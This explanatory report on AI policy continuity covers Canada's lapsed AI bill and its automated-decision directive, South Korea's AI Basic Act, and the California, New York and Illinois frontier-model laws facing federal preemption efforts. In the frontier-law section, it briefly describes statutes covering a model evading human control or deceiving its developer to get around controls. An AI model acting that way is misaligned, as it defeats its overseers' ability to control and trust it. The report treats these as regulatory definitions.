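Canada came closer to passing a statute. In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as the last of three parts of Bill C-27. The other two would have rewritten the privacy law for companies and created a tribunal to hear privacy cases.

The AI part left federal departments out and concentrated on companies with "high-impact" systems. Such a company would have had to:

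- assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results, and monitor whether its precautions worked
- keep records and publish a plain-language description of the system
- tell the minister if the system caused material harm or was likely to

The minister could have ordered an audit, or ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Fines for breaking the rules could have reached C$10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. For the worst offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm, the maximum would have been C$25 million or 5 per cent, and individuals could have gone to prison.

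The bill stalled for several reasons. It left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so companies could not tell whether the law would cover them. Civil society groups objected that the government had not consulted the public before introducing the bill, and that the minister responsible for promoting the AI industry would also enforce the rules.

In late 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, answered some of these complaints with long amendments. He proposed seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring and health care, and added duties for general-purpose models such as the ones behind chatbots. The committee studying the bill then had a substantially different law to consider. It took the privacy provisions first and made little progress on them, so it had not reached the AI part by the end of 2024. The Liberals also lacked a majority and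 could not speed up the work without support from other parties.

On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament at his request. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session, and bills that have not passed lapse, so the bill lapsed under the party that wrote it, more than two months before Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau. The House of Commons can vote to revive a government bill in the next session, but Carney called an election on 23 March, the day before Parliament was due to return.

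Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI in May 2025. Solomon soon said that he would not bring the old bill back whole. He wanted less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on adopting AI. The November 2025 budget set aside C$925.6 million over five years for public AI computing infrastructure.

### The directive and institute that continued

While the bill was in Parliament, Canada already had binding rules for the federal departments that the bill left out. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the public service, has had a Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019. The directive covers software that makes or supports administrative decisions about people, such as whether to grant a visa or a benefit. It has four main steps.

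1. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire about its purpose, data and possible effects.
2. The answers place the system at one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact.
3. The department publishes the results, tells people that it uses automation, and explains how they can challenge a decision.
4. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

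The Treasury Board can rewrite the directive without asking Parliament. Carney's government amended it in June 2025 and kept this structure. It also published a register of federal AI systems that November. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a study that found the register lets the public see the systems but not contest a decision, so challenges still depend on the directive and on general administrative law.

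The Canadian AI Safety Institute had much less time to establish itself. Trudeau's government launched it in November 2024, eight weeks before the prorogation, with C$50 million over five years. That averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's annual budget. Much of its research runs through the National Research Council, a government laboratory, and CIFAR, a research charity. The institute continued under Carney, and in July 2025 it joined the British institute and others in backing the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended.

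### Why the institutes survived

Cross-party support probably helped the British institute survive in 2024, when MPs had just recommended keeping it. It explains less about the Canadian institute's survival, because the Liberals stayed in power and a Conservative government never had to decide whether to keep it. Each institute was originally created by a single party, though.

The British institute's reputation with AI companies helps explain its survival in 2026 more than in 2024. When Labour took over in 2024, MPs feared the institute could not get access to future models, so access was not yet an achievement worth protecting. Two years later, the institute had agreements with the major developers and was briefing Burnham directly on the risks. Those relationships are still fragile. In October 2026 ITPro reported that the institute had "once again" gained access to major American models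 before release, which suggests an interruption. The government's announcement that month credited the access to work with the developers and the US government, so a change in US policy could weaken the institute even though no British government wants to end it.

Cost may explain why the UK institute lasted and the supercomputer did not. The £800 million that Labour withdrew from the supercomputer would have funded the institute for twelve years at its 2026 budget. Canada's institute costs about C$10 million a year, and the directive mostly adds to the work of existing officials. But low cost cannot explain why Labour later increased the UK institute's funding, or why Canada's bill failed even though it would have cost the government far less than it cost companies.

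A permanent civil service makes continuity easier. A new American president fills about 4,000 posts, while a new British prime minister replaces ministers and roughly a hundred political advisers. But permanent officials could not stop Burnham from abolishing DSIT, and the institute's leaders are mostly specialists from outside the ordinary civil service. Successive governments chose to keep them. Sunak's government appointed Hogarth, who was still chair under Burnham. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, was the institute's director by September 2026. The American centre's leadership has been much less stable.

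The measures differ more consistently in whom they bind. The institutes rely on companies' cooperation, and Canada's directive binds only the government, so few people outside government had a strong reason to campaign against them. Canada's bill and Labour's promised law would have put enforceable duties on developers, but neither was enacted, so a later government had nothing to repeal. A company can still refuse to let the British institute test its model, and a Canadian rejected by a private employer on an AI system's advice has no federal AI law to invoke.

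## How did South Korea's AI Basic Act survive an impeachment and a new president?

South Korea passed its general AI law, the AI Basic Act, while its president was suspended from office, and his elected successor brought it into force on the planned date. Canada's AI bill, by contrast, lapsed when the prime minister resigned.

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly, the country's parliament, voted to end it within hours and impeached him on 14 December. The impeachment suspended his powers until the Constitutional Court could rule. The table shows the crisis alongside the act's progress.

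| Date | Politics | The AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2024 | | The Assembly's science committee approves the bill |
| 3 December 2024 | Yoon declares martial law | |
| 14 December 2024 | The Assembly impeaches Yoon | |
| 17 December 2024 | | The judiciary committee approves the bill |
| 26 December 2024 | | The full Assembly passes it |
| 27 December 2024 | The Assembly impeaches the acting president, Han Duck-soo | |
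| 21 January 2025 | | The government promulgates the act under a second acting president, Choi Sang-mok |
| 4 April 2025 | The Constitutional Court removes Yoon | |
| 3 June 2025 | Lee Jae-myung wins the presidential election | |
| 12 November 2025 | | Lee's government publishes a draft enforcement decree for comment |
| 22 January 2026 | | The act and the decree take effect |

### How it passed in a crisis

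Legislators had done most of the work on the Act before the crisis began. A member of the Assembly proposed the first version in July 2020, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*, but it lapsed when that Assembly's term ended in 2024. Members of the next Assembly introduced 19 bills on the subject. The law firm Shin & Kim, in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), counted five from Yoon's conservative People Power Party, twelve from the opposition and two from members of both sides.

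The two sides wanted similar things. In June 2024, Jo In-cheol of the opposition Democratic Party introduced a bill that combined support for the AI industry with protection for people's rights, according to Asia Business Daily's *Laying the Foundation for the Advancement of South Korea's AI Industry*. By 22 November the parties had ended a stalemate over the merged text. According to the law firm Yulchon, the science committee approved it unanimously on 26 November, a week before Yoon declared martial law.

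The bill still needed two votes. The judiciary committee took it up three days after the impeachment and approved it, although members still disagreed about its scope, copyright in AI training data, and a clause on the science ministry's power to investigate companies. The ministry replied that later legislation could deal with the remaining issues, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*.

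On 26 December the Assembly passed the Act by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions (Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*). Opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats, so at least 68 of the votes in favour came from Yoon's party. The Assembly had impeached him less than two weeks earlier.

Acting president Choi could still have vetoed the bill. He received it on 10 January and had 15 days to decide, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On 21 January he vetoed three other bills that the opposition majority had passed, including one that would have stripped AI-based school textbooks of their official status. The AI Basic Act became law the same day, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's database, KLRI (2025).

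South Korea's constitution also helped. The president cannot dissolve the Assembly, and bills stay pending until its four-year term ends, so the AI bill could not be lost to prorogation as Canada's was. Yoon's martial law decree did try to ban the Assembly's activities, and the bill might have failed if members had not overturned the decree that night.

### What the act requires

Companies have four main kinds of duty under the act.

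- A company that provides "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in certain fields, must manage the risks, protect users and keep a human in charge.
- A provider of generative AI must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label what it produces. Images, video or audio that people could mistake for real need a clear label, while other content can carry an invisible one.
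- The developer of a very large model must take safety measures. The threshold is 10²⁶ computing operations in training, the same number as in Biden's reporting duty.
- A large foreign company without an office in South Korea must appoint a representative there.

The duties for high-impact AI are the most demanding and the hardest to interpret. In 정's *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), the lawyer Lee Keun-woo explains how a company should decide whether these duties apply to it.

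1. It checks whether it uses the AI in one of the fields the act lists, which include health care, energy, nuclear plants, transport, hiring, lending and school assessment. The use matters, not the company's industry. A car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI is in the hiring field.
2. It judges how serious the effects could be, including how likely errors are and how much a human really intervenes. Software that corrects typing errors in a CV would not qualify, but software that ranks applicants might. If a manager simply approves the ranking, having a human sign the decision may not be enough to escape the duties.
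3. It records its reasons, even if it concludes that the duties do not apply. If it cannot decide, it can ask the science ministry.

According to the law firm Cooley (2026), a company with a high-impact system must be able to give a "meaningful explanation" of the system's results and the main criteria behind them, and summarise the training data. It must also make an effort to assess the system's effect on basic rights before putting it in a product, which is a weaker duty than completing the assessment.

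A foreign company needs a representative if its revenue reached 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year, if its AI services earned 10 billion won, if it averages a million users a day in South Korea, or if the ministry has already fined it under a particular clause of the act. 이 (2026) takes these thresholds from the decree in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*. They currently cover OpenAI and Google, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). If the representative breaks the law while performing its duties, the company is responsible.

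The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300, a tiny fraction of the maximum in Canada's lapsed bill. South Korea's ministry would normally order a company to correct a breach and fine it only if it refused, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The exception is failing to appoint a representative, which carries a flat fine of 20 million won from the first breach. These fines would be trivial for OpenAI or Google, so a correction order or bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

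Much of the act promotes AI rather than restricting it. It gives the government a legal basis to support research, training data, data centres, start-ups and AI specialists, and requires the science minister to publish a national plan every three years. It also provides for a national AI committee under the president and an AI Safety Institute.

The institute opened on 27 November 2024, under Yoon, as part of a government-funded electronics laboratory. Its American counterpart still has no statute of its own. Lee's government kept the South Korean institute and gave it new work. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon gave the institute a central role in considering whether South Korea should join Anthropic's Glasswing project and similar international efforts, according to ZDNet Korea's *배 부총리 "한국정부도 미토스 테스트...AI가 보안 규칙 바꿔"* (2026).

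### What changed under Lee

Lee inherited an act that had not taken effect and had no enforcement decree. In South Korea, a decree fills in the details of a statute, and the government can adopt one without a vote in the Assembly. Lee could therefore influence how much the act required of companies without changing its text.

Lee began with the institutions, replacing the National AI Committee with a Presidential Council on National AI Strategy (국가인공지능전략위원회) in September 2025. According to an IAPP analysis, adding "strategy" to the name signalled a shift from oversight to economic growth. Lee also raised the science minister to the rank of vice prime minister. The new council and the science ministry then wrote *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), an action plan for making the country one of the world's top three AI powers. It also serves as the three-year plan the act requires, so Lee used a duty created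 under his predecessor to publish his own programme.

The ministry put its draft decree out for comment on 12 November 2025. Lee (2025) reported in *S. Korea* that civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while companies warned that it would harm their competitiveness. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the American think tank ITIF had already asked the Assembly for amendments, including a narrower definition of an AI system.

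Some commenters wanted the ministry to suspend the duties themselves. It refused on 24 December and kept the decree largely as drafted, but promised to enforce it flexibly (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). For at least a year after the act took effect, the ministry would neither fine companies nor open fact-finding investigations, and it could extend that period. As Lee Keun-woo points out, the duties still apply during this period. A company that ignores them is therefore breaking the law, although the ministry will not penalize it yet.

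The Assembly has amended the act without weakening its main duties. On 30 December 2025 it combined nine bills into one amendment, which wrote the new council into law, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025). Under changes that took effect in July 2026, public bodies are to consider AI products first when buying, and people who might struggle with AI are to receive support, 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported. In October the cabinet cleared another amendment, effective April 2027, which requires recipients of state project funding to share the AI training data they produce, with exceptions for trade secrets and personal information. These changes mostly add to the parts of the act that promote AI.

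The regulatory side may change more. Only two months after the act took effect, the ministry set up a study group on revising it. ZDNet Korea's *시행 두 달만 재정비 나선 AI기본법* (2026) lists five possible changes that the ministry presented as examples:

- defining a "deployer", a company that puts someone else's AI model into a service, so that it is clearer who has which duties
- limiting the deepfake rules to content that depicts people
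- replacing the computing threshold with a test of actual danger
- narrowing high-impact AI to systems intended for use in the listed fields, while possibly creating a government register of them
- making public bodies publish their assessments of AI systems

The second change would loosen the act, the fifth would tighten it, and the effect of the others would depend on the details. One unnamed person in the industry told ZDNet Korea that starting to revise the law so soon showed it was unstable. But the ministry was discussing only how to repair the act.

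### The first year without penalties

There are no fines and almost no investigations to examine, so the best evidence of compliance comes from the help desk the ministry opened for companies. It handled 552 consultations in about ten weeks, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 지원데스크, 주간 상담 3분의 1로 '뚝'* (2026). Weekly requests fell from 132 in the first week to 44 in the ninth. About half of the online questions were about labels and other transparency duties, and a fifth were about whether a system was high-impact.

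The ministry attributed the fall in questions to better understanding. Companies may also have lost interest once they had checked that they were safe from fines. The desk had received 461 online questions by late September, up from 290 at the end of March. That is about seven a week, compared with 30 a week at the start. However, 조 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that companies were still confused about labels and high-impact AI despite detailed guidelines.

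By September, the ministry had received only about ten requests to confirm whether a system was high-impact, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026). That is surprisingly few, since the listed fields cover hospitals, banks and any employer that uses AI in hiring. Just before the act took effect, the government told reporters that no service in the country was yet high-impact, though fully autonomous cars might be one day. The Korea Herald's account of that briefing limits the category to fully automated systems in critical sectors. Lee Keun-woo's interpretation is broader and would include a hiring tool whose rankings a manager routinely accepts. If companies rely on the government's comment, many will probably not request confirmation.

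The duties for very large models have had even less effect. In January, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Outsiders cannot easily check this because developers seldom publish how much computing power they use.

Foreign companies still have some reason to prepare. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, from the US International Trade Administration, advises American firms to check that they comply before they launch an AI product in South Korea. An Amazon Web Services official praised the ministry for putting guidance before punishment in the first year (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*), although a company that sells AI services in the country would prefer light enforcement.

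People harmed by AI have gained less than companies. On 16 November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, warned that it was still unclear who had which duties, and that procedures were inadequate for assigning blame and compensating victims when an autonomous AI system causes an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

The penalty-free period could end as early as 22 January 2027. The ministry wants to finish new guidelines on high-impact AI that month, but has allowed itself until the middle of the year. If it starts imposing fines in January and the guidelines are late, companies could face penalties under guidance that the ministry is about to replace. The ministry could justify extending the period to avoid this, but critics would then have another reason to doubt that the penalties will ever begin.

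### Why did the act last?

The best explanation for the act's survival through the crisis is that both parties wrote it. Neither could attack it as the other's project, and a bill with at least 68 votes from a bitterly defeated side was a poor target for a veto. MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026) noted that Lee's government still mentioned the agreement between the parties when it confirmed that the act would take effect as planned.

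Many of the legislators who drafted the act also remain involved. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026) counts nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026 and describes eight of them. Four of the eight came from members whose bills had gone into the 2024 text: Ahn Cheol-soo and Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party, and Lee Hoon-ki and Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party. Ahn wants to divide the labelling duties between developers and service providers, while Kim Woo-young wants to exempt simple editing such as colour correction. Kim Sung-won would let the state designate and manage dangerous models. None of the eight would repeal the act, although the People Power Party is now in opposition and could have disowned it.

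Authorship explains less about why Lee kept the act, because his Democratic Party already held a majority in the Assembly when it passed. The presidential election then gave the party control of the government as well. Opposition members had written 12 of the 19 bills, so Lee inherited a law that his own side had largely drafted. This makes South Korea a much easier test than the United States in January 2025, when a new president and Congress both opposed the Biden order. If the People Power Party had won the presidency, it would have needed votes from a hostile Assembly to repeal the act, so the statute would probably still have survived, though perhaps with an even weaker decree.

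The act's mix of promotion and regulation gave the new government a reason to keep it. Lee wanted to spend heavily on AI, and the act already provided legal grounds for subsidies, a planning duty and a presidential committee. Repealing only the regulatory half would have been possible, but it would have reopened an agreement in which some members had accepted industrial support and others had accepted safeguards. Lee could instead shift the balance towards growth while leaving the safeguards in law, which is consistent with the IAPP's criticism of the committee's new name.

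That freedom came mostly from the discretion the act left to the decree. The ministry wrote in its own documents, quoted by the IAPP, that the grace period should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Critics therefore argue that the act lasted because it requires so little. They are largely right that it required little in practice in 2026, when the government could not identify any high-impact services or any models above the computing threshold, and imposed no fines.

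But the timing weakens this argument as an explanation of the handover. Lee's government wrote the generous decree several months after taking office, so the decree cannot have persuaded the Assembly to pass the act or Choi to promulgate it. The low maximum fine was in the statute from the start and probably made agreement easier. Lee probably also found the act easier to keep because he could soften it by decree.

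The government says it deliberately started with light enforcement. Kim Kyeong-man, a senior science ministry official, told reporters that it was working from "the most basic level of global consensus", and officials say they care more about getting companies to comply than about punishing them. Bae added in September 2026 that South Korea was in no position to slow AI development and should focus on responsibility instead. Companies sought advice on the labels even though the ministry could not fine anyone, which gives the government's argument some support. The argument is less convincing for high-impact AI, because a company can comply by deciding for itself that the duties do not apply, and no investigator will check that decision during the grace period.

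The act is becoming harder to repeal. Between the start of the current Assembly and 19 October 2026, members and the government introduced 477 bills that mention AI, according to 오마이뉴스's *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련*. On 6 November the presidential council told ministries to consider amending the AI Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a separate one. The exceptions are defence and national security, which the act does not cover and where the council wants new laws. A later government that repealed the act would also have to replace any rules ministers had added to it.

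No government that dislikes the act has taken office since it passed. The next Assembly election is due in April 2028, and Lee's single five-year term runs until June 2030.

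## Can US states keep rules alive when Washington drops them?

A US president cannot repeal a state law. Each state legislates under its own powers, and its laws stay in force until its legislature changes them, a court strikes them down or federal law displaces them. Such displacement, called preemption, normally requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty for AI developers on his first day back in office, but he could not have ended an identical duty in a state statute.

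A large state can also change what a company does in the rest of the country.

1. The state regulates any developer whose model people use there. New York's law, for example, covers models that operate even partly in the state.
2. The developer sells the same model nationwide. Running separate safety procedures for one state would often cost more than following that state's rules everywhere.
3. If several states have different rules, the developer may follow the strictest, because that usually satisfies the others too.

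This effect is strongest when a state requires companies to publish information. A safety plan on a company's website is as useful to a reader in Texas as to one in California. The effect is weaker for confidential reports, which go only to the state's own officials, and for individual features, which a company can switch off in one state.

### Three laws from one template

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models since Biden's order. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December on condition that legislators rewrite it, and signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law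 Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws share a "core regulatory template".

All three apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and put most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

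The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows what this means for a large developer in California. The company must:

- write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including how it secures unreleased model weights
- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months
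- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger
- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and not retaliate against them

New York and Illinois changed the template in several ways.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties a year later |
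| Main differences | Protection for whistleblowers | Incident reports within 72 hours; a statement of who owns the company, renewed at least every two years | A yearly audit by an independent third party; stronger internal channels for whistleblowers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | Same as New York |
| Who can sue for these penalties | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |

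The dates and penalties for Illinois come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Wilson Sonsini (2026). Those for New York come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The penalties are small. For a company that only just qualifies as large, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The company also writes its own framework, and a vague one is easier to comply with. But if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken the framework unnoticed.

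The duty to report incidents covers less than its name suggests. The theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers without causing injuries or enormous damage, the developer would generally have to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls and, in doing so, raised the risk of a catastrophe.

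Only California's law has been in effect long enough for anyone to enforce it. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents every year, starting on 1 January 2027. New York's first such report is due a year later.

### What the states replaced, and what they did not

The states' laws contain much of the substance of Biden's revoked reporting duty and cover similar dangers.

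| Biden's 2023 duty | Closest duty in California and New York |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Lower threshold for models trained on biological data | None |
| Notice of current and planned training runs | None |
| Information on how the company protects model weights | The published framework must cover this for unreleased models |
| Results of safety tests | A public summary at release, and confidential summaries on internal use |
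| Location and power of large computing clusters | None |

The federal government has therefore lost its early warning of large training runs. Under Biden's reporting duty, officials would have learned of a run before it finished, while the states mainly collect information about models that already exist. The states have added other protections, such as incident reports, penalties for companies that break their own frameworks, and public disclosure, which was missing from the federal system because the reports that companies sent to Commerce were not public.

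State officials may share incident reports with federal agencies but don't have to. The Commerce Department also had a national security purpose. A state emergency office cannot easily take that over, and neither can New York's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the RAISE Act.

California and New York can also let developers report incidents under a federal standard instead of the state's own, if the federal standard is at least as strict. If Washington later weakens that standard, the state must withdraw its permission, and the original duty applies again. This is an unusually direct safeguard against a national reversal. Davis Polk (2026) noted that no suitable federal standard existed, so the safeguard is untested.

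New York also has some protection against capacity loss. Large developers must pay for the new office that administers the law, in shares set by the department, so the office should depend less on the state's general budget than most regulators do.

Having three similar laws also protects against repeal in any one state. If California repealed SB 53, large developers would still have most of the same duties in New York and, from 2028, in Illinois. State lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026), so few developers could afford to leave all three. Davis Polk advises developers to use the procedures they built for California in New York too. But similar laws share weaknesses. One act of Congress, or a Supreme Court ruling against the disclosure duties they have in common, could undo all three.

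### Four federal attempts to stop the states

In 2025 the House tried to use a large budget bill to block state AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress had passed the moratorium, it would have had the force of a statute preempting state law, which the administration's three later attempts lacked.

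Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It created the AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some money from BEAD, a federal programme to extend broadband. The order does not itself invalidate any state law, so the task force still has to persuade a judge that a law is invalid on other grounds. A state can also keep its law and forgo the BEAD money.

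On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework is a proposal, so it changes nothing unless Congress acts on it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, made the fourth attempt. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement about state AI laws. The draft would treat laws such as Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Under the doctrine of implied preemption, a state law gives way where it conflicts with federal law, even if Congress never said it should.

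Courts recognize implied preemption, so the FTC's argument could succeed. But a policy statement only explains how an agency reads existing law. Judges would decide for themselves whether a conflict exists, and they would first have to find a federal rule that the state law contradicts. EPIC argued in its comments that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The draft also centred on a Colorado law that the state had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

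### What have the courts decided?

The Justice Department's first target was that Colorado act. Legislators passed it in 2024 to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring, education and health care. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to stop the act from taking effect on 30 June. The company argued that the act would force it to change its Grok model's output, violating the First Amendment, and would regulate business outside Colorado, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

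The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) called this apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order. The department argued that Colorado's act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it would force companies to discriminate by making them guard against unequal outcomes, while exempting efforts to increase diversity. That argument doesn't apply easily to the frontier laws, which concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Colorado replaced the act before the court ruled.

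Judges in two other states have refused xAI's requests to suspend AI laws. In California, a district court declined to block a law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data. xAI appealed, and the state asked the appeals court to uphold the decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

The second case is xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department filed in support of xAI. On 4 September the judge refused an injunction, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law's adoption to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes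 his finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests heavily favoured Minnesota. xAI appealed the same day.

The states have kept these laws in force so far but have not won on the main constitutional questions. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, which tracks the Minnesota case, notes that the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win in the end. None of the three cases tests SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The training-data case is the most relevant to those laws, which also require companies to publish information.

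### States change their minds too

Colorado shows that state rules may not last either. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had also signed the original 2024 act, signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying consumers. The original would have required developers to take reasonable care against discrimination, and companies using high-risk systems to assess those systems' effects every year. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

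Polis signed the replacement 20 days after the Justice Department joined the lawsuit, so federal pressure may have hurried the state. It was probably not the only cause, because Proskauer described efforts already under way to amend and delay the act, and employers had worried about its cost since 2024. The state replaced the act under the governor who had approved it, before it took effect and without a court ruling.

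In Utah, federal pressure worked against a bill that had not yet become law. State representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced HB 286, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days, much as California does. Developers of popular chatbots that children might use would also have needed a child protection plan.

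On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that Fiefia's AI bill was "unfixable". A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that Fiefia withdrew it.

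The letter had no legal force, yet it may have achieved more than the administration's lawsuits. Republicans control Utah, and many of its legislators had political reasons to avoid a fight with a Republican president. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June, with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

Republican governors don't always side with the White House. Florida's Ron DeSantis has taken a much harder line on technology companies than Trump. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Sam Altman, and in September its attorney general asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* noted that DeSantis was finishing his second term. It may soon become clear how much of Florida's policy depended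 on him.

Elections can also change how states enforce their laws. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and the attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues. An attorney general can neglect a law or enforce it aggressively without a legislative vote. This matters particularly for the three frontier laws, whose main penalties apply only if the attorney general sues.

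SB 53 will have its first change of governor in January 2027, when Newsom reaches his term limit. His successor cannot repeal the law alone but will choose who runs the Office of Emergency Services, so state measures could also be redirected or lose capacity.

### The case for one national rule

Technology companies object most to having to follow many different laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued at a debate in Washington on 1 December that states could define AI products differently and make contradictory demands. Some online safety laws, for example, require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect or keep to do it. He warned that smaller firms would find compliance hardest and might withdraw from some states.

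CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption. Broadband Breakfast noted that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131.

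The patchwork argument is convincing for that larger group of laws, which cover subjects from chatbots to hiring, but much weaker for the three frontier laws. These use the same thresholds and similar definitions, and their heaviest duties apply only to large companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". Real differences remain, such as the deadlines for reporting incidents, and New York can add more by regulation.

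State officials reply that they acted because Washington did not. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said before signing SB 315 that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws, the Daily Herald reported. Fiefia argued at the December debate that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to follow. A bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress in September to regulate AI development without preempting state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

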